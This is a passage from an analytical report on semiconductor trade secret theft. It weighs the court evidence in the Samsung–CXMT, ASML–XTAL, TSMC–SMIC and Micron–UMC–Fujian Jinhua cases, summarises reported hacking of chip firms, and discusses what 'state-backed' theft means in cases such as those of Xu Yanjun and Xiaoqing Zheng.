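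In August 2026 Jeon went further, testifying that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had planned from the beginning to develop DRAM by stealing Samsung's recipe. He said the company had no research facilities when it was founded and did not intend to do its own research. His account appears in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*, which relied on a report by the South Korean newspaper *Maeil Business*. This is an insider's allegation about two men who were not on trial in his case, and he made it while awaiting a decision on his own appeal. His cooperation then helped take two years off his sentence.

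Jeon also changed his account of whether former Samsung engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory. At his first trial he argued that they could, but on appeal he said that this was impossible. The first claim helped him because it could explain CXMT's recipe without stolen documents, and the second fitted his new role as a cooperative witness. The notebook gives some independent support to the second claim, since someone who could remember 600 steps and their settings would be unlikely to risk writing them down.

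#### Kim and the supplier's employee

Kim, a former department head at Samsung, also moved to CXMT. Prosecutors found that he leaked documents on deposition, the stage that adds material to the wafer, along with data on seven critical processes. He allegedly received assets worth tens of billions of won in return. South Korea's National Intelligence Service detected signs of a leak and asked prosecutors to investigate in May 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'*.

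Kim also colluded with Bang, who had worked for one of Samsung's partner companies, to give CXMT technical design data that belonged to a semiconductor equipment supplier. A new fab can use such data to set up its machines or commission similar ones, which it could not do with a process recipe alone.

The first court sentenced Kim to seven years. An appeal court reduced this to six in July 2025 because he had cooperated with the investigation (Financial News, 2025). The Supreme Court then sent the case back, ruling that disclosing the secrets was a separate crime from using them. The lower courts had treated disclosure as part of use. At the retrial in April 2026, the Seoul High Court also convicted Kim of disclosure and raised his sentence to six years and four months, with a fine of 200 million won. It added three months to Bang's sentence of two and a half years.

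These convictions establish that Samsung's technology reached CXMT, but not how much of CXMT's later production depended on it. A court can find that a company received a secret without deciding how much difference it made there.

CXMT also obtained know-how lawfully, by acquiring DRAM patents that had originally belonged to the German memory maker Qimonda and by hiring people from Qimonda, Infineon, Micron and Taiwan's memory companies. Son and colleagues, who want much harsher penalties, accept that this must be distinguished from theft. They also complain about the delay of almost ten years between Jeon's move and his first sentence, by which time no prison term could undo the transfer of the recipe. They propose letting courts provisionally ban the use of a technology before any indictment. Such an order might stop a company in South Korea, but it is hard to see how a Seoul court would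 enforce it on a fab in Hefei.

### Other employees and other recipients

In September 2024, South Korean police also accused Choi Jin-seog, a former executive at Samsung and SK Hynix, of using Samsung's DRAM process technology at Chengdu Gaozhen, a company he had founded with investment from the city of Chengdu. Prosecutors had already charged him in 2023 with taking plans of a Samsung fab to build a copy in Xi'an. He denied wrongdoing. Both accounts come from investigators, so they are weaker evidence than the CXMT convictions.

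Some employees take secrets without any arrangement with a recipient. A man who worked at SK Hynix's subsidiary in China, also named Kim, printed and photographed documents on image sensors in 2022. Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, was among the companies that had offered him a job, and he used some of the confidential material to prepare his résumé. According to Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month prison term in August 2026. The judges worried that foreign competitors could easily take domestic technology "under the pretext of recruitment". An employer can learn quite a lot by asking candidates for a detailed account of their work, even if it never hires them.

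The court acquitted him of another charge, over material he had taken on hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips directly that matters for the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used with AI processors. The technology did not fully meet the government's definition of "advanced technology", so taking it was not the offence prosecutors had charged. Of everything he took, this may well have been the most useful to an AI chip maker.

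Know-how also leaks from lesser-known suppliers. In June 2026 the Daejeon High Court upheld prison terms for former researchers at a South Korean company for leaking wafer-polishing technology to a Chinese firm, according to Edaily's *승진 탈락하자…반도체 기술·인력 중국에 넘긴 연구원, 2심도 실형* (2026). Polishing has to leave each layer flat enough for the next one to print in focus. One of the men turned to the Chinese firm after he was passed over for promotion, and he helped bring it staff as well as documents.

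Some thefts from chip makers do not transfer the ability to make chips. Ahn Seung-ho, a former vice president who ran Samsung's intellectual property centre, obtained internal Samsung documents and used them to bring a patent suit against the company. The Seoul High Court again sentenced him to prison on 27 October 2026 (백, 2026, *삼성전자 기밀 유출해 특허소송 제기한 前 삼성 부사장, 2심도 징역형*). A count of trade secret convictions at Samsung would include him, though his case did not involve a rival's fab.

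Guy Galanti was a senior manager at Green Technology Investments (GTI), an Arizona company that services and rebuilds semiconductor testing machines. GTI had designed an add-on that let such a machine find microscopic defects on wafers made of glass instead of silicon. Between January and August 2025, Galanti secretly sent photographs, software and other information about the add-on to the head of a competing company in Taiwan, who wanted to recreate it. The two communicated through encrypted messages, deleted emails and wrote false invoices, according to the US Justice Department's account in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

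Galanti pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal a trade secret. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to time served, a little over nine months, and three years of supervised release. Chen Li-ming got ten years for a theft that also benefited an equipment supplier. TSMC's 2 nm process is worth more than an add-on for a testing machine, but the laws also differ. Taiwan treated Chen's crime as a matter of national security, while American prosecutors charged Galanti with ordinary commercial theft.

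The clearest European conviction came in July 2025, when a court in Rotterdam sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer to three years in prison. He had worked for ASML and the Dutch chip maker NXP, copied files from his employers, and shared information with a person in Russia about setting up a semiconductor production line. The court convicted him of breaking the sanctions on Russia, which forbid this kind of technical help. A sanctions charge suits such a case because the prosecution only has to show what kind of help went to Russia, not that each file met the definition of a trade secret.

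### ASML and XTAL

ASML accused a group of its former employees in Silicon Valley of starting their own company and building it around what they had taken from ASML. An employee who takes a file to an existing competitor, by contrast, has to fit it into that company's way of working.

Brion, an ASML subsidiary, writes software for lithography. The features on a modern chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light from a DUV machine, so the light blurs them and rounds off their corners. Brion's software calculates how to distort the pattern beforehand so that it prints correctly. The programs are long and depend on years of comparing predictions with real wafers, but they consist only of code. Former Brion employees founded XTAL in 2014 to sell a competing product, and ASML sued XTAL in a California state court two years later. At the trial, ASML's lawyers said that one engineer had taken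 the source code, about two million lines.

In November 2018 the jury found against XTAL and awarded ASML $223 million in damages. XTAL filed for bankruptcy the following month. In May 2019 the court entered a final judgment for $845 million, which ASML had little hope of collecting. ASML did obtain most of XTAL's intellectual property, which was probably worth more to it than a claim on a bankrupt company.

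The dispute over China's role began in April 2019, when the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that the stolen technology had gone to a Chinese company with links to the country's science ministry. XTAL's founder, Yu Zongchang, had also founded Dongfang Jingyuan Electron, a related company in Beijing. ASML rejected the idea that it was the victim of a national conspiracy. It said a handful of its own employees had stolen from it to sell a rival product to an existing ASML customer in South Korea.

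ASML knew the evidence best, but it also sold many machines in China and had a reason to play down any state involvement. The verdict doesn't settle whether a state was involved, because a civil misappropriation claim doesn't require the jury to decide that. The judgment did not shut down XTAL's sister company in Beijing, Dongfang Jingyuan. In its 2021 annual report, ASML warned that Dongfang Jingyuan might be selling products in China that infringed ASML's rights, which Dongfang Jingyuan denied.

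### TSMC's two suits against SMIC

Richard Chang, who had run a Taiwanese foundry that TSMC bought, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000. TSMC sued SMIC twice in SMIC's first decade. In December 2003 TSMC alleged in a federal court in California that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees, asked some of them to bring trade secrets, and infringed TSMC's patents. The companies settled before trial in January 2005, and SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years. The settlement does not prove what SMIC took, but $175 million was a large sum for a young company to pay over a claim it thought groundless.

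TSMC sued SMIC again in August 2006, in Alameda County, California, saying that SMIC had broken the agreement and was still using TSMC's secrets, including in newer processes. This case reached a jury, which decided most of the claims in TSMC's favour in November 2009. The companies settled again within days, before the jury could consider damages. SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC shares and warrants worth about 10 per cent of SMIC, and Chang resigned as SMIC's chief executive.

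The 2009 verdict is therefore the best evidence that SMIC's early processes drew on stolen TSMC know-how. It is also evidence that SMIC hired a large group of people who had worked with the TSMC documents it acquired, a combination far more useful than either the people or the documents alone. By the time Liang Mong-song arrived in 2017, SMIC had been learning from former TSMC staff, lawfully and unlawfully, for 17 years.

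### Intrusion by hackers

Hackers can take a company's files without recruiting anyone, but they have to find the useful ones among millions and work out what they mean. In 2020, the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft described the best-documented hacking campaign against chip makers. It found that a group it called Chimera had broken into at least seven chip companies around Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, over about two years. CyCraft did not name the victims.

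According to CyCraft, the hackers usually logged in with stolen passwords through the same remote connection that employees used. They disguised their main tool as a Google Chrome update. Then they altered the memory of the server that checks passwords so that it would also accept a password of their own for any account in the company. Employees could still log in as usual and noticed nothing. The hackers were looking for chip designs, source code and the software kits that customers use to program the chips.

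CyCraft, a private company, attributed the campaign to China, partly because of the tools and partly because the hackers kept the long working hours of Chinese technology companies and took Chinese holidays off. Working hours are easy to fake, and outsiders would find it difficult to check the rest of the technical evidence. No court has examined the attribution.

The Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported in November 2023 that Chimera had also been inside NXP's network, from late 2017 until early 2020. The hackers started with employees' account details from old leaks at other websites and guessed passwords until some worked. To get past the second check, a code sent to the employee's phone, they changed the phone numbers on the accounts. They then looked for chip designs and sent what they found to ordinary cloud storage services, where the traffic would not stand out.

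NXP learned of the intrusion by chance, when investigators looking into a break-in at the Dutch airline Transavia found traces that led to NXP. The company said that the theft had caused no material damage because the designs were too complex to copy easily. That argument has some merit, though NXP had an obvious interest in making it. A copier would still have to adapt a stolen design to a factory's process, and customers who want NXP's chips for cars also need years of testing and support. The files could be much more useful to someone looking for weaknesses in the chips, which NXP also makes for bank cards and passports.

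More recent reports describe attempts whose results are unknown. In July 2025 Proofpoint, an American security company, reported that three groups it considered aligned with China had sent phishing emails to Taiwan's chip industry between March and June. One group used hijacked university accounts to pose as graduate students looking for work, and wrote to recruitment and personnel staff, who open attachments from strangers as part of their job. Another group posed as an investment firm and wrote to financial analysts who follow the industry. These analysts would not have process recipes, but might well know about a company's orders, delays and plans for new plants.

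Proofpoint told Reuters that the campaigns had targeted about 15 to 20 organisations, from small businesses to large international companies. It could describe the emails and malicious software in detail because it filters its customers' mail, but it sees much less of what hackers manage to take. The campaigns are therefore evidence that these groups were interested in chip companies, but they can't be counted as successful thefts.

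### Who took what, and for whom

The table leaves out the Chengdu allegations, the cases that centered on a small amount of material, and the Micron files that reached UMC and its Chinese partner, Fujian Jinhua, through departing employees.

| Victim | Recipient | Material | Route | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit | 2 nm etching data and other process files | Former employee and serving staff | Four final prison terms; company liable for poor supervision |
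| Samsung | CXMT, China | 18 nm DRAM process | Staff who changed employer, and a supplier's employee | Criminal convictions |
| GTI, United States | Competitor in Taiwan | Design for inspecting glass wafers | Serving manager | Guilty plea |
| ASML and NXP | A person in Russia | Information on setting up a production line | Employee | Conviction for breaking sanctions |
| ASML | XTAL, United States | Lithography software | Former employees who founded a rival | Civil judgment for $845 million; state role disputed |
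| TSMC | SMIC, China | Manufacturing processes | Recruited staff | Settlement in 2005; jury verdict, then settlement, in 2009 |
| NXP and at least seven Taiwanese firms | Unknown | Chip designs and code | Hackers with stolen passwords | Reported by investigators and the press; Chinese origin alleged |

Three of the seven recipients were companies in Taiwan or the United States, one of them Japanese-owned. Screening only for links to China would have missed Chen, who helped one of TSMC's own suppliers, and Galanti, who helped a Taiwanese company that competed directly with his employer. Chinese companies did receive the material most obviously useful to a competing fab, which came from Samsung and, in SMIC's early years, from TSMC.

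In every case that reached a verdict or a guilty plea, someone with authorised access took the material or handed it over. This is partly because insiders know which of the company's documents matter and can often explain them to the recipient. But insiders are also easier to convict, because they can be identified and found, they keep notebooks and phones, and they often still live in the country where they stole. A hacker working from abroad may never face trial, and the victim may not notice the theft. Court records are therefore useful for studying how employees steal, but they are poor evidence of what share of all stolen know-how employees account for.

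## The Micron case: from stolen files to a state-owned factory

Like Samsung, Micron, the only American company that makes DRAM, lost files to managers who were changing employers. In Micron's case, the new employer was under contract to develop memory technology for a factory that the Chinese government had paid for. Court decisions in Taiwan and the United States show how far prosecutors could trace the files towards that factory.

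### The managers and the files

In 2013 Micron bought Rexchip, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, and Rexchip's former chairman, Stephen Chen (Chen Zhengkun), became president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. He also ran the fab that made Micron's 25 nm DRAM. Chen resigned in July 2015 and by September was a senior vice president at United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry that made logic chips and had no advanced DRAM technology.

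Chen then recruited from his old company. J.T. Ho, who had worked on fitting the steps of Micron's process together, joined UMC in November 2015. Kenny Wang followed in April 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), Wang passed Micron information to Ho while he still worked at Micron. In his last weeks there, he downloaded more than 900 files, saved them to USB drives or a personal Google account, and ran a clean-up program on his laptop to hide what he had done. He told Micron that he was joining his family's business and signed a declaration that he had kept nothing.

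Prosecutors identified eight trade secrets, the first of which was the whole collection. Three of the others were "travelers", which describe a manufacturing process from start to finish: 233 pages for Micron's 25 nm DRAM, 302 for 20 nm and 360 for the next generation, its most advanced at the time. (By comparison, the researcher who left Samsung for CXMT filled twelve pages.) Two spreadsheets contained the settings for ion implantation. Another contained the design rules, including how far apart the parts of the chip must be to avoid interference. The last was a 260-page document that compared the newest process with earlier ones and explained why Micron had made particular changes. This document may have been the most useful of all to a company new to DRAM, because a recipe doesn't include the reasons for its steps.

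UMC later admitted some of what happened next, and the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* lists the facts. UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's computer. Chen then approved two laptops that were off the company network, which let staff keep reading Micron's files without the IT department noticing. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules for the new memory. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC in February 2017, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops. Someone had reformatted the other laptop's hard drive and withheld the laptop from them.

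### The agreement with Jinhua

Chen also helped negotiate the deal that gave UMC a reason to want DRAM technology. Under an agreement that took shape in early 2016, UMC would develop the manufacturing process, Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese company, would build the fab and make the chips, and the two would own the technology jointly. Jinhua was to provide $300 million for development equipment and pay UMC another $400 million as the work progressed. The companies did not hide the agreement, which Taiwan's economics ministry approved in April 2016.

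The Chinese government had named DRAM a national priority because the country's electronics makers depended on imports. Jinhua was founded in February 2016 solely to make DRAM, with $5.65 billion from the government and government bodies, and its two main shareholders were state-owned companies. According to Huxiu's *福建晋华与长鑫* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the plan was to start building the fab in Jinjiang in July 2016 and begin production in 2018, with a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month.

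In October 2016 Chen, UMC and Jinhua held a recruiting fair in northern California, with Chinese officials present. The next day the mayors of Jinjiang and nearby Quanzhou joined them on visits to the equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor. Prosecutors alleged that Chen announced at the fair that UMC had already transferred technology to Jinhua. Their indictment describes that technology once as a 25 nm chip and once as UMC's own "F32nm" design. The difference matters because Chen had made 25 nm chips at Micron. UMC says it did not hand over the first process until September 2018.

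UMC and Jinhua also filed five patents and a further application, naming Ho as an inventor. Prosecutors said the filings contained information the same as, or very similar to, that in two of Micron's travelers. Patenting a stolen secret makes it public, but it also gives the patent holder grounds to sue. In February 2017, the month of the searches, Chen became Jinhua's president.

### Lawsuits, an export ban and a guilty plea

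Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in California in December 2017. They sued Micron in China for patent infringement. In July 2018 a court in Fuzhou, the capital of Jinhua's home province, ordered Micron's Shanghai company to stop selling certain chips and its Xi'an company to stop making and importing several memory modules. The order covered only some of Micron's products, but President Trump told the United Nations in 2019 that the Chinese company had obtained patents for a nearly identical product and that Micron "was banned from selling its own goods in China", according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). The American indictment does not connect the Fuzhou suit with the patents that allegedly contained Micron's secrets.

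On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a listed company without a licence. Three days later the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang. Most of the alleged conduct had taken place in Taiwan, but prosecutors could cite Micron's servers in the United States, Wang's Google account and the California trip.

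According to Huxiu, Commerce said it imposed the ban because Jinhua was close to adding a large amount of DRAM capacity, which could threaten the long-term survival of American suppliers. Nikkei Asia's *China makes inroads in DRAM chips in challenge to Samsung and Micron* attributes the ban to the theft allegations. Officials presumably had both reasons in mind, and they didn't have to prove a theft in court before imposing the ban.

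The first verdict came in Taiwan, where the Taichung District Court convicted Ho, Wang and a third engineer, Rong Le-tien, in June 2020 and fined UMC NT$100 million. UMC settled with Micron in November 2021. Two months later, on appeal, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院) acquitted Rong and cut the other sentences sharply, according to TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022). However, a November 2024 order from the same court shows the case against Rong back before it, with UMC listed as a co-defendant.

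Between those two Taiwanese rulings, on 28 October 2020, UMC pleaded guilty in San Francisco to one count of trade secret theft. It paid $60 million and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua, and the Justice Department dropped the conspiracy and economic espionage charges against UMC. The department had said in *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018) that each company faced a maximum fine of more than $20 billion. UMC therefore paid less than 0.3% of that maximum, which would have been a good reason to settle even if it thought it could win.

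UMC said that two employees had broken their contracts by bringing in Micron's information, and that American law holds a company responsible for such acts even if its senior management doesn't know about them, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 (2020). UMC was right about the law, but the explanation is awkward as a defence because a senior vice president had approved the off-network laptops.

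| Defendant | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| UMC | Guilty plea to one count, 2020; $60 million fine | NT$100 million fine in 2020; NT$20 million on appeal, forgiven after two years without an offence |
| Ho | Charged; never appeared | 5½ years in 2020; one year and a NT$1 million fine on appeal |
| Wang | Charged; never appeared | 4½ years in 2020; six months and a fine on appeal |
| Rong | Not charged | 6½ years in 2020; acquitted on appeal; case back in court by 2024 |
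| Chen | Charged; never appeared | Not among those convicted |
| Jinhua | Acquitted, 2024 | Not among those convicted |

Micron settled with Jinhua in December 2023. In May of that year, the Chinese government had barred Micron's chips from "critical infrastructure", citing cybersecurity. The Daily Journal calls the ban retaliation for Jinhua's blacklisting four and a half years earlier, but Washington's much broader controls on chip technology, begun only seven months before the ban, were probably the larger grievance. Micron promised to invest another 4.3 billion yuan in its Chinese packaging plant and sent its chief executive to visit. *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg report published by Air Freight News, suggests these were attempts to pacify Beijing. The settlement may have been another, so it is weak evidence of how strong Micron thought its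 claim was.

### What prosecutors had to prove against Jinhua

Jinhua's trial opened in San Francisco in early 2022 before Judge Maxine Chesney, without a jury. The company faced three charges: conspiracy to commit economic espionage, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and economic espionage by receiving and possessing stolen secrets. For the third, prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jinhua had received, bought or possessed a Micron trade secret, knowing it was stolen or obtained without authorisation. They also had to prove the link to a foreign government that distinguishes economic espionage from ordinary trade secret theft.

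To prove the conspiracy charges, prosecutors had to show that Jinhua had knowingly agreed with others to steal or receive Micron's trade secrets, but not that the company had received them.

The link to the government was probably the easiest part to prove, given who had paid for Jinhua. UMC's plea and cooperation helped show that Micron's files contained a trade secret. It was harder to prove what Jinhua had received and what it knew. Because a company can know things only through people, the prosecution had to show whose knowledge counted as Jinhua's, and it relied mainly on Chen. Before the trial, Chesney summed up the prosecution's theory, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted Chinese Chipmaker Seeks Vindication in US Trial*: "You want to say Mr. Chen is Jinhua."

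Prosecutors had to show that Jinhua had received Micron's secrets or had joined a plan to get them, and the dates made that hard. Ho and Wang took the files between October 2015 and April 2016, and Wang used the design rules that summer. Chen was a UMC executive throughout and had negotiated the agreement with Jinhua on UMC's behalf, so what he knew in 2016 was UMC's knowledge first. After he became Jinhua's president in February 2017, a court could more easily treat his knowledge as Jinhua's. But even if he knew about the theft at UMC, that alone would not show that the stolen files had reached Jinhua.

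Federal prosecutors argued at the end of the trial that three Jinhua executives had conspired to steal Micron's technology (Eslinger, 2023, *Fujian Jinhua Execs Stole Micron IP, Feds Argue At Trial's End*). The three individual defendants, Chen, Ho and Wang, stayed away from the trial, so they could not be questioned there. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China.

Before the trial, Jinhua's lawyers argued that more than six million documents contained no email or witness statement reflecting an agreement with UMC to steal or improperly obtain Micron's information. Although this was the defence's description of the evidence, UMC was cooperating with the government and had a strong incentive to produce such a document if it had one. In August 2023 Jinhua's chair testified by remote link from China that the company "would never" use stolen secrets. According to Law360's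 *USA v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*, the chair was less convincing on cross-examination and could not explain how an outside auditor had confirmed that Jinhua's memory technology was free of stolen material.

Chesney found Jinhua not guilty on all three counts on 27 February 2024. She ruled orally, and the one-page written order does not include her reasons. Bloomberg reported that she concluded prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. That leaves open whether she doubted that the secrets had reached Jinhua, that Jinhua knew of the theft, or both.

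The two American outcomes are consistent. UMC admitted to ordinary trade secret theft over a single secret, which its employees had brought in and used on a UMC project in Taiwan. That offence was complete before anything went to China, and prosecutors did not need to show a benefit to a foreign government. Jinhua could be guilty only if the wrongdoing extended to it, and UMC never admitted that it did. UMC maintained that it had checked the process for unauthorised information and passed none on. That account served UMC's interests, but prosecutors were relying on its cooperation and could not easily dispute it.

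### What became of the factory

Jinhua's plant was months from full production when the export ban took effect. American suppliers' staff left the site on the first day, according to Huxiu, and equipment makers stopped installing machines and answering emails. Support also ended for the software that tracked wafers through the fab, which came from IBM. UMC suspended its work two days after the listing. Caixin's *Taiwan's UMC Pleads Guilty in U.S. Trade-Secret Theft Case* (2020) says the ban nearly bankrupted Jinhua and forced it to halt construction of the $6 billion plant. The ban was a separate decision by the Commerce Department, so an acquittal could not by itself lift it.

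Jinhua survived. In August 2023 an association of chip companies warned that it had become part of a network of fabs that Huawei was secretly building. In 2025 Nikkei Asia's sources described it as making small batches of lower-grade DRAM for consumer electronics, with Huawei's help. Huxiu's commentary of August 2026 puts its capacity at 40,000 wafers a month and its target for the year at 60,000, the figure originally planned for 2018. The commentary gives no source for these numbers, and they are hard to reconcile with the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production*, which describes CXMT as widely regarded as the country's only mass producer. However, a fab with capacity for 40,000 wafers a month may sell far fewer good chips than that capacity would allow.

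The ban explains why production stopped in 2018. It also makes the value of the stolen files very hard to judge, because it came just before the fab would have shown what yield it could reach. Jinhua's failure to produce is therefore not evidence that the files were useless. Jinhua later made small batches, but by then it had received help from Huawei and had spent years on its own work on the process, so those batches are poor evidence that the files were useful.

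There is a little evidence about the time saved. UMC went from having no advanced DRAM technology to handing over a process in about two and a half years. That is fast, but UMC had also hired the former head of Micron's 25 nm fab and several of his former staff, who could lawfully use their skill. UMC described the process as similar to one already in mass production in 2012, so Jinhua would have started about six years behind even if everything had gone to plan. The files on newer generations might have helped it catch up later, but the project stopped too early to tell.

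Prosecutors estimated that the eight secrets were worth between $400 million and $8.75 billion to UMC and Jinhua, including the research costs the companies avoided. The lower figure equals the fee Jinhua had agreed to pay UMC, which suggests that prosecutors took it from the contract. That fee covered two generations of DRAM development, including the work of UMC's engineers, so it does not measure what the stolen documents contributed.

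Comparing Jinhua with CXMT gives some idea of how much the ban hurt Jinhua. CXMT also began in 2016 with a new fab and public backing, but the Commerce Department did not put it on the Entity List while it was building up production. *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (Zhang, 2026) puts CXMT's share of the world DRAM market at 10 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. Huxiu's commentary attributes the difference partly to CXMT's own research and its care over patents, but leaves out the South Korean convictions over Samsung's DRAM process. If the courts are right, both companies' projects drew on stolen recipes, and CXMT, which kept its suppliers, became the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Two companies are too few to establish that the ban explains the difference, and CXMT may have been better run, but a lack of stolen documents clearly did not hold Jinhua back.

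### A state purchase, or a customer who did not know

The Justice Department described the case as a state buying a stolen process through an intermediary. When UMC pleaded guilty, Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen said the company had stolen so that China could become self-sufficient in memory "without spending its own time or money to earn it". That last claim is exaggerated, since Jinhua had agreed to provide $700 million. But much of the evidence fits the department's account. The Chinese state wanted DRAM, created Jinhua to make it, and gave the development work to UMC, a foundry with no advanced DRAM technology. That was an odd choice unless Jinhua was paying for Chen and what he could bring with him. Local officials travelled with Chen to California, and Jinhua made him its president in the same month that investigators searched UMC.

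The other reading is that Jinhua was a customer. Taiwan's government had approved its contract with UMC, a large listed company that was responsible for developing the technology. China's industry minister, Miao Wei, said that "Jinhua is innocent" because it had obtained the technology from UMC. Jinhua might have chosen Chen's team for its experience, and experienced engineers could have developed a 2012-era process without copying anything. Prosecutors charged no Chinese official and did not allege in the indictment that any official had asked for Micron's files.

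Public money and a state interest in the result are beyond dispute, but there is much less evidence that Jinhua knew of the theft at the time of the agreement. Its defence is weaker for the later period. Micron had sued Jinhua by name by December 2017, and according to UMC, Jinhua accepted the process nine months after that. Jinhua may have believed UMC's assurances that the process was clean, but it had been warned. Micron could have won its civil suit by showing only that Jinhua had reason to know of the theft, without proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the two companies settled two months before Chesney's verdict.

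## What state support means, and what courts have required as proof

The Chinese government paid for Jinhua's factory, yet American prosecutors could not convict the company of economic espionage. Officials and journalists often call such a case "state-backed" theft. The phrase can mean that a government owns the company that received the secrets, subsidises that company, ordered the theft, gained from the theft, or defended the accused afterwards. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one can be true without the others.

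### Five meanings of "state-backed"

Ownership is the easiest form of state support to check. Nobody disputed that Jinhua's main shareholders were two state-owned companies. An owner stands to profit from whatever its company acquires, but may not know how the company acquired it. Few people would conclude from the US government's stake in Intel that the government directs the company's hiring.

Subsidies and talent programmes reach far more people than state ownership does. Judge William Nardini's 2024 appeals court opinion in *United States v. Zheng*, a case about a theft from General Electric (GE), describes the Thousand Talents Program, which the Chinese Communist Party oversees. Since 2008 the programme has offered salaries, research money and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge gained in the United States to China. Local governments add their own rewards. In 2017 the science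 bureau of Liaoyang, a city in north-eastern China, advertised a 15 per cent tax rate, cash and easier bank loans for accredited high-tech companies. An engineer can earn all of this through skill alone, but the money creates a temptation to steal, because a stolen drawing can produce results sooner.

Tasking means an intelligence service asks someone to get particular information. The clearest example is the case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security. Posing as a member of a science association, Xu invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk in Nanjing in 2017, then asked for increasingly specific material on the company's composite fan blades for jet engines. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. He agreed to meet Xu in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in November 2021 of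 conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. An appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2024, and three months later the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange.

Prosecutors easily connected that crime to a government because a government officer had committed it. In most cases, though, a state can benefit from a theft without doing anything. If the Dutch press was right about where XTAL's lithography software went, China gained a domestic supplier of it whether or not any official had asked for the code. Almost any useful technology that reaches a country will benefit its government in this loose sense, at least through taxes.

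A government's protection of a company after a theft is poor evidence that the government ordered it, because governments defend their companies abroad for many reasons. Some of what looks like state protection is also the company defending itself. Pangang, a Chinese state-owned industrial group, claimed the legal immunity of a foreign state to try to escape an American prosecution over DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had made the process a priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, to get it. Liew allegedly recruited DuPont employees and supplied the technology to Pangang companies under contracts worth about $28 million. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he received a 15-year sentence.

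Pangang's claim to immunity depended on the word "instrumentality", which two statutes define differently. The Economic Espionage Act's definition is broad enough to cover a company that a government substantially sponsors but does not own. Courts have read the sovereign immunity statute to require that the foreign state directly own a majority of the company, so a company can count as an instrumentality under the espionage law without qualifying for immunity. China's government did not directly own a majority of the Pangang companies, so in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused them immunity under that statute. In 2025 it also rejected a claim under older judge-made law, because the companies had not shown that they performed functions like those of a government agency.

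Prosecutors won those arguments, but six days after the trial opened on 7 July 2026, the Justice Department dropped all charges "with prejudice", which means it can't bring them again. It gave no reason. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving conduct that was decades old and had crossed borders. Liew's conviction remains the best evidence that someone stole DuPont's process for Chinese companies, but no jury decided what those companies knew.

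Hytera, a radio maker in Shenzhen, is an even weaker example of state protection. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola Solutions about $765 million after finding that Hytera had used Motorola's trade secrets and copied its code, though the trial judge later reduced the sum. Hytera then asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its newer radios did not infringe Motorola's rights. Any defendant can file such a suit, so the filing doesn't show that officials intervened, though a friendly court at home might help a company. The suit also didn't spare Hytera in America, where the company pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets.

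### Xiaoqing Zheng and the volunteer spy

American law does not require prosecutors to prove that a foreign government tasked the defendant. The leading decision on this point concerns Xiaoqing Zheng, who developed turbine seals for GE's power division in Schenectady, New York. These seals stop steam or gas escaping around a turbine's moving shaft. He was also general manager of one Chinese company that planned to make turbine seals, and in April 2016 he founded another with his nephew, Zhaoxi Zhang. He told GE about his Chinese business early that year. GE saw no immediate conflict but warned him not to use its information.

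Zheng encrypted GE files, hid them inside pictures and emailed the pictures to himself. In 2017 he twice sent GE files to Zhang in China and told him to delete everything after downloading it. GE found more than 400 encrypted files on Zheng's work computer and installed software to record his screen. In July 2018 the software recorded him hiding 40 files in a photograph of a sunrise, which he emailed to himself with the subject line "nice view".

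The evidence connecting Zheng to the Chinese government was just as detailed. The Thousand Talents Program had selected him in 2012. In March 2016 Zhang wrote to him that the governor was about to visit their company, and in August that a provincial committee had approved a 50 million direct investment fund. In January 2017 Zheng drafted a progress report to local leaders that cited the national five-year plan. His companies also signed or drafted agreements with two public universities and a state-owned enterprise's research institute.

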